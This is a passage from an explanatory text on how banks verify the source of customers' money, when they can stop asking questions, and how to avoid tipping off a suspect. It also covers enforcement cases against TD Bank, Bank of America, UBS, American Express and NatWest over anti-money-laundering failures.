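The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the engineer chose both the savings rate and the number of years. Saving 15% for 16 years or 30% for eight would give the same total. A customer who knows the size of the gap can nearly always find a pair of numbers to fill it. The calculation shows only that an engineer on this salary could have saved £86,000.

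The account history is more informative. If the engineer had saved 20% of her pay, or £600 a month, and left it in this account, the balance would have passed £9,000 after 15 months. It never did, so she didn't build up the savings here, but plenty of people keep their savings somewhere else. The investigator should ask her where she kept them, and can also check the bank's records for money leaving this account. Her salary was paid into it, so any savings from that salary held elsewhere must have been moved out.

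The investigator may find a standing order for £600 a month to a building society. The engineer can then send the building society's statements, which show the savings growing until they were transferred out last month. A statement from the account that sent the £210,000 shows £86,000 arriving from the building society and £124,000 from the solicitor. Together, these records support her whole answer. The investigator can disregard the £400 difference between £86,000 and the engineer's estimate.

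She may instead find that nearly all the salary went on the mortgage, bills and restaurants, with no regular payments to savings. The bank's own records would then contradict the engineer's answer, leaving £86,000, or 41% of the deposit, unexplained. The engineer could still be innocent of laundering. She might have won the money at a casino and been embarrassed to admit it, or her parents might have given it to her and asked her to keep quiet. But the bank has more reason to worry than before, because it now has an apparently false answer as well as an unexplained sum.

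The most useful document here is the statement for the account that sent the £210,000, because it shows who paid in the £86,000. A good investigator would ask for it before discussing the engineer's savings habits.

The £124,000 is well documented, but the documents show only the source of funds. They do not show how the engineer came to own so much of a flat, which is a question about her source of wealth. Suppose that two years ago she owed £280,000 on the mortgage, and someone then paid off £100,000 in a lump sum. The solicitor's transfer would be genuine, but most of it would represent the lump sum. JMLSG identifies early repayment as the main laundering risk in lending. A retail bank would not normally investigate an ordinary customer's mortgage history, but it might if the engineer were a minister's daughter and enhanced due diligence applied.

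### What counts as evidence

The Wolfsberg Group recommends evidence from reputable third parties, such as company registries, banks, accountants, lawyers and notaries. It leaves banks to judge how much to rely on each. The table gives typical examples for a British customer. A bank would not necessarily ask for every item listed in a row.

| Claimed source | Useful evidence | What may remain unclear |
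|---|---|---|
| Salary | Payslips or annual tax certificates, matched to the employer's payments on a bank statement | Whether the customer saved the money or spent it |
| Property sale | The completion statement, the Land Registry record and a transfer from the solicitor | How the customer paid for the property |
| Inheritance | The grant of probate, the estate accounts and a transfer from the executor or solicitor | How the dead person acquired the money |
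| Business income | Accounts, tax returns, contracts or invoices, and the business's bank statements | Whether the sales were real |
| Gift or loan | A signed letter or loan agreement, a transfer from the giver or lender, and evidence of where that person got the money | Whether the money already belonged to the customer |
| Cryptoassets | Bank payments to an exchange, the exchange's records of purchases and sales, and a trace of the coins between wallets | Who controlled the coins when they were outside the exchange |

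In each case, the bank needs evidence both that the event happened and that this particular money came from it. For a property sale, the Wolfsberg Group suggests using a land registry record to support the source of wealth and a wire from the customer's lawyer to support the source of funds. A payslip proves that the engineer earned enough to save, but not that this particular money came from her earnings.

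Inheritances can be difficult to check because the paperwork may be decades old. In England, the grant of probate is a public document that gives the value of the estate, but it doesn't show how much each heir received, so the estate accounts are more useful. If the papers have disappeared, the Wolfsberg Group advises banks to consider whether the story is plausible and try to corroborate its key events. A man who says his grandfather sold a shipping company in 1961 may not have the contract, but a newspaper of the time may have reported the sale.

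For business income, the bank compares what the business claims to earn with what a business of that size could earn. JMLSG suggests a similar check on new businesses. If the owner has invested more than someone of that age and experience would probably have, the bank may need to ask whether the business has another, undisclosed owner. The shoe repairer could produce accounts showing $18,000 a week in repairs, but an accountant may have prepared them from the owner's own till records, so invoices for nine times as many heels would be more convincing.

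If a customer received the money as a gift, the bank also asks about the giver. If the engineer's brother gave her the £86,000, JMLSG advises the bank to consider why he gave it to her, confirm how they are related and decide whether to verify his identity. If he earns £25,000 a year, the bank will also want to know where he got the money. Loans need similar care because a launderer can lend money to himself through a company he secretly controls and then produce a genuine loan agreement.

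Arithmetic is least helpful with cryptoassets, because their prices have risen so much. Someone who bought £2,000 of bitcoin at the right time could easily have made £86,000, but so could someone who was paid that bitcoin for stolen credit-card numbers. The date of the purchase and the payment for it matter more than the gain. A blockchain publicly records transfers between addresses, but not the owners' names. An exchange's records can connect a named customer to an address, and tracing software can follow the coins from there. The trail becomes much less reliable if the coins have passed through a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where they came from.

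### When the bank can stop asking

The Wolfsberg Group expects a bank to gather enough information for a coherent picture of a customer's wealth that an independent person could review, but the bank need not verify the customer's exact net worth.

This standard implies that a bank can reasonably stop inquiring when the evidence explains all but an unimportant part of the money, the important facts do not depend on the customer's word alone, and nothing else in the file contradicts them. How much evidence the bank needs depends on the risk. It might accept an engineer's unsupported word about the last £2,000 of a £210,000 deposit, but it should not accept her word about £86,000 when its own records conflict with her account. No official guidance gives a percentage of the money that the evidence must explain.

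Requiring documents can be hard on honest people with poor records. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision recommends that banks keep records for at least five years after a relationship ends, so a customer who closed a savings account in 2015 may be unable to get statements for it. A bank that always insisted on documents would reject her, even though a forger could supply them. The Wolfsberg Group therefore allows exceptions for long-standing customers and for places where such records are hard to obtain. The bank should record what it tried, why the evidence is missing and how it will compensate, such as by reviewing the customer's transactions more often.

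The investigator does not usually make the final decision on a suspicious case. The FFIEC describes her passing her findings to a person or committee with authority to decide whether to file a SAR. In Britain, the decision maker is the nominated officer, an employee whom the bank appoints to receive colleagues' suspicions and decide whether to report them to the National Crime Agency. The Basel Committee wants the anti-money-laundering officer to have no responsibility for bringing in business, so that the person who decides about the engineer's £86,000 has no reason to want the deposit.

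Whatever it decides, the bank needs to record the decision. In the innocent version of the engineer's case, the record could be as short as "£124,000 from flat sale, confirmed by solicitor's transfer; £86,000 from savings, confirmed by building society statements". The Basel Committee expects banks to keep records of their reviews and conclusions.

American regulators now expect less documentation when a bank decides not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). The FFIEC's manual still tells banks to document the specific reason for not filing. In October 2025, however, FinCEN and the banking regulators stated that the BSA requires no such record, and that a short statement is usually enough if a bank chooses to keep one. The FFIEC now refers its examiners to that guidance. A bank would still be sensible to record its reason, since in a later investigation that record could be the only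 evidence that the bank made inquiries.

### When the customer can't or won't answer

When a bank asks a customer where £86,000 came from, she may say that she has lost her papers and offer to write to her old building society, or she may say that her money is none of the bank's business. The second reply is more worrying, but after either one the bank still doesn't know where the money came from.

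If the evidence falls short, the Wolfsberg Group suggests that a bank may:

- refuse to open the account
- raise the customer's risk rating
- restrict what she can do with the account
- monitor her transactions more closely
- end the relationship.

Regulation 31 of Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 (*Part 3 Customer Due Diligence*) makes the FATF's standard for incomplete checks compulsory. A bank that cannot complete its checks must stop the customer's transactions, end the relationship and consider making a report. It may therefore respond to missing information with closer monitoring only if it can do without that information. The regulations require banks to examine the source of funds "where necessary", so a bank's duty to do so depends largely on whether it decides that it needs to know where the money came from.

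A bank that ends the relationship has to decide what to do with the money. *Part 3 Customer Due Diligence* permits the bank to return a deposit to the person who made it, but if the bank has to make a report, it needs consent from the authorities before returning the money. Otherwise, a launderer could pay in £86,000, refuse to answer questions and get back a transfer from a respectable bank.

The National Crime Agency has seven working days to refuse consent. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that. An innocent engineer who planned to buy a new house with the money could lose the house while she waits.

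In the United States, banks have more room to decide. FFIEC's *Due Diligence Programs for Private Banking Accounts* requires them to have procedures for when to refuse an account, suspend transactions, file a suspicious activity report or close the account if they cannot complete their checks on a wealthy foreign client. The police may ask a bank to keep a suspicious account open so that they can watch it. The FFIEC advises banks to get such a request in writing, with its purpose and duration, but leaves the final decision to the bank.

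American banks have also been able to cite their reputation as a reason for closing an account. The *BSA/AML Examination Manual Change History Log* (2026) records that in February 2026 the FFIEC removed references to reputation risk from several parts of the manual, including the section on suspicious activity reports. A bank that wants to close the engineer's account would do better to cite the unexplained £86,000 than a general concern about bad publicity.

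Sometimes a customer withdraws the request once the bank starts asking questions. The bank must still consider filing a report. *Requirement to cease transactions*, written for inspectors at Britain's tax authority, which supervises some businesses other than banks, suggests searching transaction data for cancelled transactions and asking what the business did about them. The same search would be useful at a bank. A customer who leaves may also try another bank. If that bank learns that an earlier one turned her away over concerns about illicit activity, the Basel Committee advises it to consider enhanced checks, a report or a refusal.

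### Asking without tipping off

British banks face a conflict when they start to suspect a customer. *The Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations (2017) make suspicion of money laundering a reason to carry out due diligence, which may involve asking the customer more questions. But once someone has made a report, bank staff commit the crime of tipping off if they reveal it to the customer and this is likely to damage an investigation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A guilty customer who learns of the report could move the rest of the money or destroy records.

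An ordinary question is not tipping off. When the bank first asks about the £210,000, nobody has reported the engineer, and any customer might expect a question about such a large payment. The risk of tipping her off arises after a report. Suppose the nominated officer has reported that the engineer's savings seem to be invented, and the investigator then calls to ask for the name of everyone who has paid her since March. Even if the investigator doesn't mention the report, the engineer could probably guess that one has been made.

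In this situation, the FATF's exception lets a bank stop asking questions and file a report instead. The British version applies once the bank has made its report and further due diligence would amount to tipping off. It does not let the bank treat the checks as passed. If the bank suspects that the £86,000 came from crime, it still needs consent before moving the money.

The exception also harms innocent customers. If the bank stops asking, the engineer loses the chance to explain that her parents gave her the money. She may know only that her payment is late and that nobody at the bank will tell her why. It is therefore usually better to ask early, while the payment is merely unusual. A bank that puts off an awkward conversation until it has a strong suspicion may no longer be able to have it safely.

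It also helps to word a request as routine, such as "Could you send us the statement for the account this came from?", rather than say "Our financial crime team doesn't believe you saved this." After making a report, the investigator should check with the nominated officer before contacting the customer again, and branch staff need an agreed reply for when the customer asks about the delay. They should not invent a computer fault, because that would be a lie and the customer might discover it if she called again.

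American banks must also keep SARs secret and, according to the FFIEC, may not reveal whether one exists. If staff could tell customers when no report had been filed, anyone who was refused an answer could infer that they had been reported. A customer cannot sue the bank for filing a report or for not telling her about it.

### How the checks go wrong

The investigator can ruin the inquiry by suggesting an answer. If she tells the engineer, "The sale leaves £86,000, so I suppose the rest is savings?", the engineer learns the size of the gap and an acceptable way to fill it, and only has to agree. The file may then record that the customer explained the balance as savings, and a reviewer couldn't tell that the explanation came from the bank. Online forms can cause the same problem by offering a list of respectable sources to choose from. The investigator should ask an open question before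 revealing her calculations, and record both the question and the answer.

Documents can also seem to corroborate each other when they all depend on the customer's word. An accountant's letter may confirm the engineer's savings because she told the accountant about them. A company registry often contains only what the company filed. Two banks can also rely on each other. The bank that sent the £210,000 may have accepted the £86,000 because the engineer had held an account elsewhere for 12 years, while the receiving bank is reassured that the money came from another bank. The investigator needs to find out how a document's author knew the information before counting the document as independent evidence.

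Checks also fail when the customer's profile is wrong. If the engineer opened her account as a student and nobody has updated her profile, her ordinary salary may set off alerts, and staff may get used to dismissing them. The FFIEC expects American banks to update customer information when monitoring reveals an important change. JMLSG recommends that wealth managers consider reviewing higher-risk clients at least once a year.

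But updating a profile can also hide a problem. An employee tired of alerts about the shoe repairer could stop them by raising the customer's expected deposits from $2,000 to $18,000 a week. Software that learns from past activity might make the same change on its own after a few months. The FFIEC advises banks to restrict who can change an expected-activity profile and to require senior approval for most changes. The person who approves the change should also ask what evidence supports the new figure, because a history of unexplained deposits does not show where the money came from.

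In private banks, the employee who knows the client best often depends on keeping the client happy. A relationship manager may have visited the client's factory and met his family, and could notice things that an investigator working only from records would miss. JMLSG values this knowledge, but warns that managers can become too close to clients, gain a false sense of security and come under their influence. A manager whose bonus depends on a £20 million account is also poorly placed to decide whether the bank should refuse it.

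JMLSG lets a relationship manager vouch for some things. If a client is famous and the manager has met him in person, the manager may certify a published photograph as a true likeness, and the bank can use it as part of its identity check. The manager can vouch for the likeness because he has seen the client's face, but he is much less likely to have seen how the client first became wealthy.

In exceptional cases, when a client cannot meet the usual standard of evidence, the Wolfsberg Group suggests that the file explain why the relationship manager is comfortable with the account. It accepts how long the manager has known the client as one possible reason. That seems risky unless the manager also has to say what he has learned in that time. He might write, "I visited the factory in March and saw 40 people making valves," which someone else can check. Long acquaintance alone doesn't provide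 that kind of evidence, and a dishonest client could have used those years to win the manager over. JMLSG recommends that senior staff independently review higher-risk relationships at least once a year. They could start by reading the file without the manager's opinion of the client.

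## Banks punished for not looking

A bank can ask about a payment only if somebody notices it. Large banks rely mainly on software for this, and managers decide what the software examines and how many people read its alerts. In October 2026 American regulators penalised two very large firms, five days apart, for monitoring payments badly. BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026) reports penalties of $1.2 billion for Bank of America and $350 million for American Express. A 2024 case provides the fullest public account of how a bank stops looking.

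### Eighteen trillion dollars

TD Bank is the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In October 2024 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and accepted that the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* was true. FinCEN issued a civil order that added many details, which TD neither admitted nor denied.

TD's monitoring software used rules called scenarios, each of which alerted an analyst to one pattern, such as money leaving an account soon after it arrived. From about 2011, TD excluded from monitoring most checks, transfers between accounts at TD, and domestic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), the network that carries wages and household bills. Between January 2018 and April 2024, the software did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value.

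The $18.3 trillion is the total value of the transactions TD didn't monitor, not an estimate of dirty money. It averages about $1,250 a transaction, and much of it was presumably salaries and electricity bills. A bank may reasonably spend less effort on low-risk payments, but TD had raised its own risk rating for domestic ACH payments to medium in 2012, largely because it wasn't monitoring them. An executive then rejected a proposal to start monitoring them. For more than a decade, the bank did not systematically review what it had excluded from monitoring.

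TD monitored some payments with scenarios that could hardly catch anything. In 2017 the bank introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and customers used it to move more than $75 billion. In 2020 TD added Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. They flagged a personal account that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Because customers could move only $10,000 by Zelle in 30 days, a launderer would have had to use nearly the whole 30-day limit within five days to set off an alert. In 2021 TD executives told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that they were monitoring Zelle.

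In 2011, TD had also switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. It also had no scenario for sudden changes in a customer's own behaviour. Such a change was the oddest thing about the shoe repairer's deposits, so TD probably would not have flagged them.

### A budget that could not grow

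TD expected each department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". It spent less on American anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%. The chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote in a 2019 email of the bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget barely changed. He and the officer responsible for day-to-day compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act both listed working within a flat budget as an achievement in their self-assessments. FinCEN found that TD spent an order of magnitude less than its peers.

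Every alert costs money because an analyst has to read it, and this affected what TD was willing to look for. When managers reviewed the scenarios for high-risk countries, they approved only changes that "would have no impact or lower the volume of false positives". Staff could take a country off the list but could not add one. TD admitted that it added no scenarios between 2014 and late 2022 and removed at least nine. According to FinCEN, managers in 2021 described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely required.

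Someone at TD very likely understood the danger of not testing alert thresholds. In February 2018 another American bank settled a criminal case that rested partly on its decision to stop testing whether its thresholds were too high. The executive who later became TD's BSA officer assured an oversight committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" of this kind, but TD had effectively stopped by then. Over the next five years it tested the thresholds of one scenario out of about 40.

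### The man with the gift cards

Da Ying Sze tried to launder money through several banks and found TD's rules by far the most permissive. He and his associates moved about $474 million through TD between January 2018 and February 2021. They deposited cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, in accounts belonging to shell companies and other people, then quickly moved it out by wire or by official check, which a bank draws on its own funds. Sze gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions.

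On 21 July 2020 a security camera in a midtown New York branch photographed Sze making a $372,000 cash transaction while the account holder sat in the background and took no part. Sze put through another $290,000 at a different branch the same day.

When American banks report a cash transaction above $10,000, they must name the person who carries it out as well as the account holder. TD's form filled in the account holder's details automatically, and staff often added nothing else. As a result, TD filed 564 reports, covering about $413 million, that did not identify Sze as the man handing over the cash. To complete them properly, a teller would have had to ask him who he was and whose money he had brought, which were also the obvious questions for checking whether he was laundering money.

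Employees strongly suspected him of laundering money. In August 2020, one branch manager emailed another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." In February 2021, an employee noticed that the network had bought more than $1 million in official checks with cash in one day and asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

The BSA officer received regular reports in which Sze's network stood out. The February 2020 report named two of the network's companies, which had bought $8.5 million in official checks, $8.3 million of it with cash. She was the only recipient, but she said she hadn't read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too. FinCEN adds that one of the customers, supposedly a clothing company, put through between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, including during the pandemic,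 when many businesses that rely on cash had much less of it. The BSA officer never asked why. According to FinCEN, her only comment was a request to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

Two other networks helped bring the total to more than $670 million. The first, which claimed to sell jewellery and precious metals, moved about $123 million through at least five shell companies. The cash scenario that TD had switched off would have produced about 161 alerts on the network's main account. The second network withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia, where TD had no branches. Five TD employees took bribes to open accounts for this kind of scheme, and one of them opened an account while the branch was closed.

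In other cases that FinCEN describes, TD had asked customers about their annual sales but did not follow up when their transactions far exceeded the amounts they gave. A company that said it installed heating and air conditioning had reported annual sales of at most $500,000, but it moved more than $3.5 million in nine months and bought hundreds of airline tickets and visa services. FinCEN considers this pattern typical of human trafficking, but TD never questioned where the money came from. A group of customers in finance and property had told the bank to expect annual sales of no more than $1 million, then put through more than $1 billion in about nine months. More than $650 million of it came from a cryptocurrency exchange, and TD did not know who had originally sent it or why.

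### What TD pleaded guilty to

TD Bank pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy with three aims: willfully failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, knowingly failing to file accurate cash reports, and laundering money. Its holding company pleaded guilty to committing the first two offences. The laundering part of the charge cites a provision on moving criminal money across borders, which fits the Colombian withdrawals, so it seems to rest on the acts of the bribed employees. TD accepted responsibility for those acts, and prosecutors did not have to show that any executive had avoided finding out about them.

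TD paid about $3.1 billion in total. The Justice Department obtained a fine of $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million. FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.3 billion, the OCC $450 million and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. These add up to almost $3.8 billion, but the OCC's and Federal Reserve's penalties counted towards the larger ones (ABA Banking Journal, 2024), and FinCEN gave credit for part of the criminal payment.

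TD Bank Group (2024) emphasised in its announcement that it had actively cooperated with the authorities for several years. FinCEN agreed that the cooperation was generally good, but complained that TD had been slow to disclose that some of the problems were continuing.

The OCC (2024) also restricted the bank's growth, a sanction it can't simply pay off. TD agreed to five years of probation, with a monitor for the Justice Department for three years and one for FinCEN for four, so outsiders will be checking its work until at least late 2028. It had nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024, and that August it began phasing in new monitoring software. In May 2026, BNN Bloomberg reported that TD described its anti-money-laundering work as coming along. At the same time, the group announced a quarterly profit of 4.25 billion Canadian dollars, roughly equal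 to the whole American penalty.

### Was TD willfully blind?

TD Bank's managers knew that they were leaving transactions unmonitored. A Justice Department announcement, published by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, calls the omissions intentional. But willful blindness requires a belief about a particular fact, and a manager could be practically certain that some of the 14.6 billion unmonitored transactions were criminal and still have no idea which. Section 1956, the main American laundering offence, requires knowledge about the money in a particular transaction. Lord Scott's test in the *Star Sea* would raise the same difficulty because it requires suspicion about specific facts.

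Prosecutors avoid this problem when they charge a bank with failing to maintain its program. They then have to show that managers knew the program didn't work, and regulators, auditors and consultants had told TD's managers so.

The monitoring failures seem best described as recklessness about the laundering itself. The risk was serious and obvious, and managers accepted it to save money. Poor management also contributed, since a software upgrade due in October 2017 was not finished until December 2019. But poor management doesn't explain why managers kept rejecting changes that would have produced more alerts.

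FinCEN describes two decisions that come closer to willful blindness. In September 2019 a committee of senior executives learned that TD had never given a risk rating to 1.6 million customers. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk. The committee recommended against any special effort to rate them, partly because it would compete with other projects, and discussed how to "align on messaging to regulators". Separately, the BSA officer had staff remove several recommendations, including one to "dig deeper for more individuals", from a draft briefing for senior managers about accounts that moved money abroad.

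In both cases someone had good reason to think there was more to find and turned down a chance to find it. FinCEN writes that managers "turned a blind eye" to the unrated customers. However, a manager who was short of staff could have made either decision without caring whether the customers were criminals. The remark about messaging is more suggestive, but it could refer to hiding the problem or just to describing it consistently.

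Some employees who dealt with Sze went beyond willful blindness. If the back-office employee meant "100%" seriously, he or she already believed the money was dirty, so there was nothing left to avoid learning. The BSA officer's conduct may have fallen short of willful blindness. If she honestly thought that colleagues were handling the reports she left unread, her failure was negligence, even though it was one of the most damaging in the case.

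### Bank of America's late reports

FinCEN's order against Bank of America, the second-largest American bank with about $2.7 trillion in assets, covers January 2018 to July 2025. The bank failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion* (2026), which relays the Treasury's announcement. Over $1 billion of that involved national security or other risks the government prioritizes. These risks included Chinese money-laundering networks, which often buy drug cartels' dollars and sell them to people trying to get around China's limits on moving money abroad.

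The bank admitted that its anti-money-laundering program did not meet minimum requirements, that it failed to file required suspicious activity reports, and that it did not carry out proper due diligence on correspondent accounts it held for foreign financial institutions. FinCEN's rules require an American bank to establish which markets the foreign institution serves and what activity to expect, and then to review periodically whether the payments fit. When they don't, the American bank can't call the sender as it could its own customer. It has to ask the foreign institution, and keep asking if the answer is slow or vague.

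A bank that files a late report has by then recognised that the transaction was suspicious, so the signs were visible to someone who looked. Establishing when anyone looked is harder. TD filed several of its late reports only after the police had asked about the customer, so in those cases it had learned more from the police than from its own monitoring.

FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America and the OCC imposed one of $750 million, but FinCEN credits the OCC's penalty against its own. The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million to settle apparent violations of sanctions on Iran, Russia and others. The U.S. Treasury therefore puts the total at just over $1.21 billion, rather than the $1.96 billion that adding all three amounts would give. *Bank of America Pays Record-Breaking Penalty of $1.2B* (Smoak, 2026) refers to a record in its headline, but the record is the OCC's $750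 million penalty, the largest that agency has imposed. FinCEN's penalty against TD was $100 million higher than its penalty against Bank of America.

TD's penalty was also higher than Bank of America's, though less money was involved. FinCEN put TD's unreported suspicious transactions at about $1.5 billion, less than a third of the amount Bank of America reported late. When setting a penalty, FinCEN considers whether management knew of the failings, whether the bank had broken the rules before and how much it gained. TD did badly on all three, which may explain the difference. It had already paid $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report a lawyer's Ponzi scheme.

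Bank of America admitted the facts and violations in FinCEN's order, whereas TD admitted only what was already in its guilty pleas. But these actions against Bank of America were all civil, and it admitted willfulness only in the civil sense. That admission means poor management can't fully explain the violations, but it leaves open whether the bank was reckless or willfully blind. Conscientious investigators with too many cases could also file reports late, so the important evidence would be what managers knew about the delays and what they did when staff asked for help.

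### A repeated failure and a ten-year one

On 3 August 2026 UBS Financial Services, the Swiss bank's American brokerage, agreed to pay $125 million for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. Miller Chevalier's *FinCEN Imposes $125 Million Civil Penalty Against UBSFS* attributes the case largely to changes that the brokerage failed to make after a 2018 FinCEN order. The brokerage paid $14.5 million under that order, according to the law firm Troutman, so the second penalty was more than eight times as large.

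UBS had agreed to a regulator's order on the problem, so it could hardly claim not to know what to look for. Its managers needed to ask whether anyone had made the required changes. If they knew the work was unfinished and carried on anyway, they were reckless. If they believed staff who said it was complete, the failure looks more like poor management, although a firm under such an order ought to check. The clearest example of willful blindness would be a manager who cancelled an audit for fear of the findings.

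The OCC found that American Express National Bank concentrated on the risks of its fairly small range of deposit accounts and paid too little attention to credit and charge cards, its main business. Over a decade, the bank failed to properly identify and report about $13 billion in suspected trade-based laundering, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026). In trade-based laundering, criminals disguise transfers as payments for goods, for example by paying an inflated invoice. The bank needed to ask whether cardholders' purchases were plausible for their businesses.

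The OCC's central finding was that the bank had not maintained a program reasonably designed to comply with the BSA. In its announcement, the OCC made no claim about what anyone at American Express believed. The company neither admitted nor denied the findings. It did not expect the penalty or the cost of fixing the program to change its financial forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

Inadequate staff and weak training suggest poor management, and a decade is long enough for that to become recklessness if anyone senior noticed. A company could innocently end up with a risk assessment that barely covers the cards by copying one from an ordinary bank, where deposits are the main concern. That would be much harder to excuse if someone had pointed out the gap.

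The same decision can fit any of the three descriptions, depending on why someone made it. The table lists evidence, most of it hypothetical, that would support each one.

| What happened | Evidence of willful blindness | Evidence of recklessness | Evidence of poor management |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD's BSA officer did not read the cash reports closely. | She thought a customer was probably laundering money and asked for fewer reports so that she would not have to confirm it. | She knew that nobody was reading them and let it continue. | She honestly believed that colleagues were reading them. |
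| TD left 1.6 million customers unrated. | Executives thought certain customers were probably criminals and stopped staff from rating them to avoid finding out. | Executives expected many high-risk customers and put other projects first. | Executives misunderstood the sample and thought the risk was small. |
| Bank of America reported transactions late. | Managers told investigators to leave particular files unopened because they expected to find crime in them. | Managers knew that cases were piling up and refused to hire. | Managers relied on figures that wrongly showed cases moving on time. |
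| UBS did not complete the changes. | Managers cancelled a test because they expected it to show that the work was unfinished. | Managers knew that the work was unfinished and carried on. | Staff had reported the work as complete. |
| American Express neglected its cards. | Managers excluded cards because they thought particular cardholders were laundering money. | Managers knew that cards carried most of the risk and left them out to save effort. | Managers used a risk assessment written for a different kind of bank. |

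Emails and instant messages are the most likely source of evidence about whether a bank was willfully blind or only reckless, and the public has seen far more of TD's than of the other banks'. Regulators have little reason to look for this evidence, because FinCEN can impose the same civil penalty for recklessness as for willful blindness, and the OCC did not have to establish either to fine American Express. A prosecutor who wanted to charge an executive with money laundering would have to prove more than recklessness.

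## Banks punished for overriding or explaining away warnings

Bank staff who notice something wrong usually can't stop it alone. They have to convince a colleague with more authority, who may have reasons to keep the customer. In the cases below, employees raised concerns for years while the accounts stayed open.

### Fowler Oldfield's cash

Fowler Oldfield was a gold dealer in Bradford, England. The fullest account of its time at NatWest is the judge's sentencing remarks, *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) -v- National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021), which rest on an agreed statement of facts. NatWest rejected the company as too risky in 2011. The relationship manager who wanted the account applied again with more information, and the bank accepted on condition that he stay close to the customer and carry out an extra review after six months. No document shows whether he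 did the review.

NatWest expected Fowler Oldfield to have sales of about £15 million a year and to deposit no cash. Over roughly five years, the business deposited £365 million, almost five times what that forecast implied, including £264 million in cash.

Until November 2013, the company had mostly received electronic payments and withdrawn cash to buy gold. It then began depositing cash and sending electronic payments to gold suppliers. Its monthly cash deposits rose from about £149,000 that November to £2.35 million in June 2014, and at the peak it was depositing up to £1.8 million a day.

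In December 2013, a month after the cash deposits began, Fowler Oldfield's risk rating fell from high to low without anyone reassessing the company. NatWest was reclassifying its customers in bulk and had changed Fowler Oldfield's label from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". This may have lowered the rating, though the bank could never say for certain. Its monitoring software also treated cash delivered to the bank's cash centres as cheques, which it checked less strictly.

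Staff at the cash centre in Washington, in north-east England, complained repeatedly in the summer of 2014 that the notes smelled musty, as if they had been stored for a long time, and that a surprising number were Scottish. The staff set up their own team to watch the deposits. The manager of the Basingstoke centre called the deposits the most suspicious activity he had ever seen. At Walsall, according to Legal Futures' *Fraudsters lied about retaining Manchester solicitors to fool NatWest*, cash arrived uncounted in black bin liners that split under the weight, and staff moved it into hessian sacks. Some other branches and centres took in between £12 million and £43 million and reported nothing.

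From November 2013 to June 2016, NatWest employees filed 11 internal reports about Fowler Oldfield, and the bank's software raised 10 alerts. NatWest sent the authorities no suspicious activity reports (SARs) about the company itself until it learned of a police investigation in June 2016, after which it sent 13.

### Why the investigators accepted the explanation

A new office in Borehamwood handled most of the alerts. Its staff were inexperienced and often left, and many of them prioritised closing an alert within 30 days over investigating it thoroughly. They didn't have the customer's due diligence forms or risk rating and didn't ask for them, so they had little with which to check the relationship manager's explanation that Fowler Oldfield had changed its business model. Cockerill found no assessment in the records of 19 investigations of whether this explanation was credible.

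He argued, among other things, that the company had hired a large Manchester law firm to check all its customers. Legal Futures reports that Fowler Oldfield was a client of the firm, but that the firm had no record of any such instruction. An investigator could have tested the claim by asking Fowler Oldfield for the firm's engagement letter.

In June 2014 the relationship manager recorded that the change of business had "significant money laundering implications", but his note did not lead to a review. In 2015 he assured colleagues that the activity was fully explained, and they accepted this. NatWest's barrister suggested that the manager saw the customer often and may have come to trust it. NatWest dismissed him in 2018 for gross misconduct, but there is no suggestion that he took part in the fraud.

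Other people's doubts did not reach the investigators. The National Crime Agency asked NatWest about Fowler Oldfield in July 2014 because of the Scottish notes. Staff in the bank's financial intelligence unit then questioned the relationship manager's explanations, but nobody entered their concerns in the database the investigators used. The Basingstoke manager took his worries to a financial crime manager, who thought the explanations already on file were sufficient.

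Closing an alert also made the software less likely to raise another, because it learned from earlier closures. When NatWest finally did another full review in March 2016, the reviewer described heavy use of cash as "common to the sector", apparently without looking at the transactions.

### What NatWest pleaded guilty to

NatWest was convicted of breaking the due diligence rules, not of money laundering. It admitted three offences under the Money Laundering Regulations 2007, which were failing to monitor the relationship adequately, to match its monitoring to the risk, and to apply enhanced monitoring to a high-risk customer. These are strict liability offences, so the prosecutor did not have to prove that anyone at the bank knew or suspected anything. The case was the first criminal conviction of a bank under the regulations and the first time the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which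 regulates British financial firms, had brought criminal charges for money-laundering failings, according to the FCA's *NatWest fined £264.8million for anti-money laundering failures*.

Cockerill described the bank as "in no way complicit" in the laundering but "functionally vital" to it. She calculated the fine by starting with the £287.8 million that Fowler Oldfield had deposited during the period covered by the charges. She took off 40%, mainly because the offences were not laundering itself, and doubled the result to reflect medium culpability. She then added 15%, largely so that managers and shareholders would feel the fine, and took off a third for the guilty plea.

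£287.8 million × 0.6 × 2 × 1.15 × ⅔ ≈ £264.8 million

NatWest earned only about £400,000 in fees from Fowler Oldfield and lost more than that on a loan to the company, so profit is a weak explanation for what the bank did.

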